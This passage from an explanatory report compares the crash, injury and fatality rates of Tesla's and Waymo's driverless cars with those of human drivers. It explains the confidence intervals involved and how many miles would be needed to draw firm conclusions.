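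Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that the cars crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because companies have to report very minor contacts, such as backing into a pole at 1 mph. The insurers' institute judged that only 22 per cent of automated-car crashes on public roads were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied here, Tesla would have had about three such crashes in 800,000 miles, which is close to the rate it gives for human drivers. Three crashes are too few for a firm conclusion.

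Tesla has since removed the monitors from some of its cars. In July it claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with no "notable" incidents (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By mid-October it was reporting no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles (AutoGuide, 2026, *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*). This total leaves out miles driven with a monitor on board, and some cars still had monitors in August.

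With no injuries in 3.11 million miles, the 95 per cent interval for the injury crash rate runs from zero to about 1.2 per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 per million miles, so the result is encouraging if the streets are comparable. They may not be, because Tesla keeps its driverless cars on slower streets and can remove the monitors first where the cars perform best. The record is also too short to assess the risk of serious injury, since human drivers at Waymo's Austin benchmark would have caused only about 0.5 serious crashes over the same distance.

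### What the data show about deaths

Traffic deaths are so rare that even Waymo's record is too short to show whether its cars cause fewer of them than human drivers do. The United States has about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for failure-free testing, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet's rate is lower takes about 250 million miles without a death. Waymo's cars have driven farther than that, but their record includes deaths.

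Westword counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by August 2026, none of which was considered the company's fault. In two, human drivers struck an empty Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas, an SUV hit a man in the road and he fell against a Waymo. The Waymo had detected him and slowed to about 5 mph, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*.

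The 271.3 million miles include two fatal collisions, since the Dallas crash falls outside the cities and months they cover. The rate is therefore 0.7 per 100 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 2.7. The US average is well inside that interval. Excluding the two collisions because Waymo was not at fault would be misleading unless the human figure also excluded drivers who were not at fault.

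Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and includes them in its figure for serious crashes. That figure is good indirect evidence about the risk of death, because the speeds and collisions that kill people also cause serious injuries. In another study, the company simulated how its software would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. However, such a study covers only crashes that human drivers have had, so it can't identify new ways for a machine to kill someone, such as driving on with a pedestrian underneath the car.

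If Waymo's true rate of fatal collisions were half the US average death rate, it would need to drive about 1.3 billion miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was below that average. That is almost five times what it had driven by June. Its software and operating areas will change many times over 1.3 billion miles, so the result would be an average across many versions of the service.
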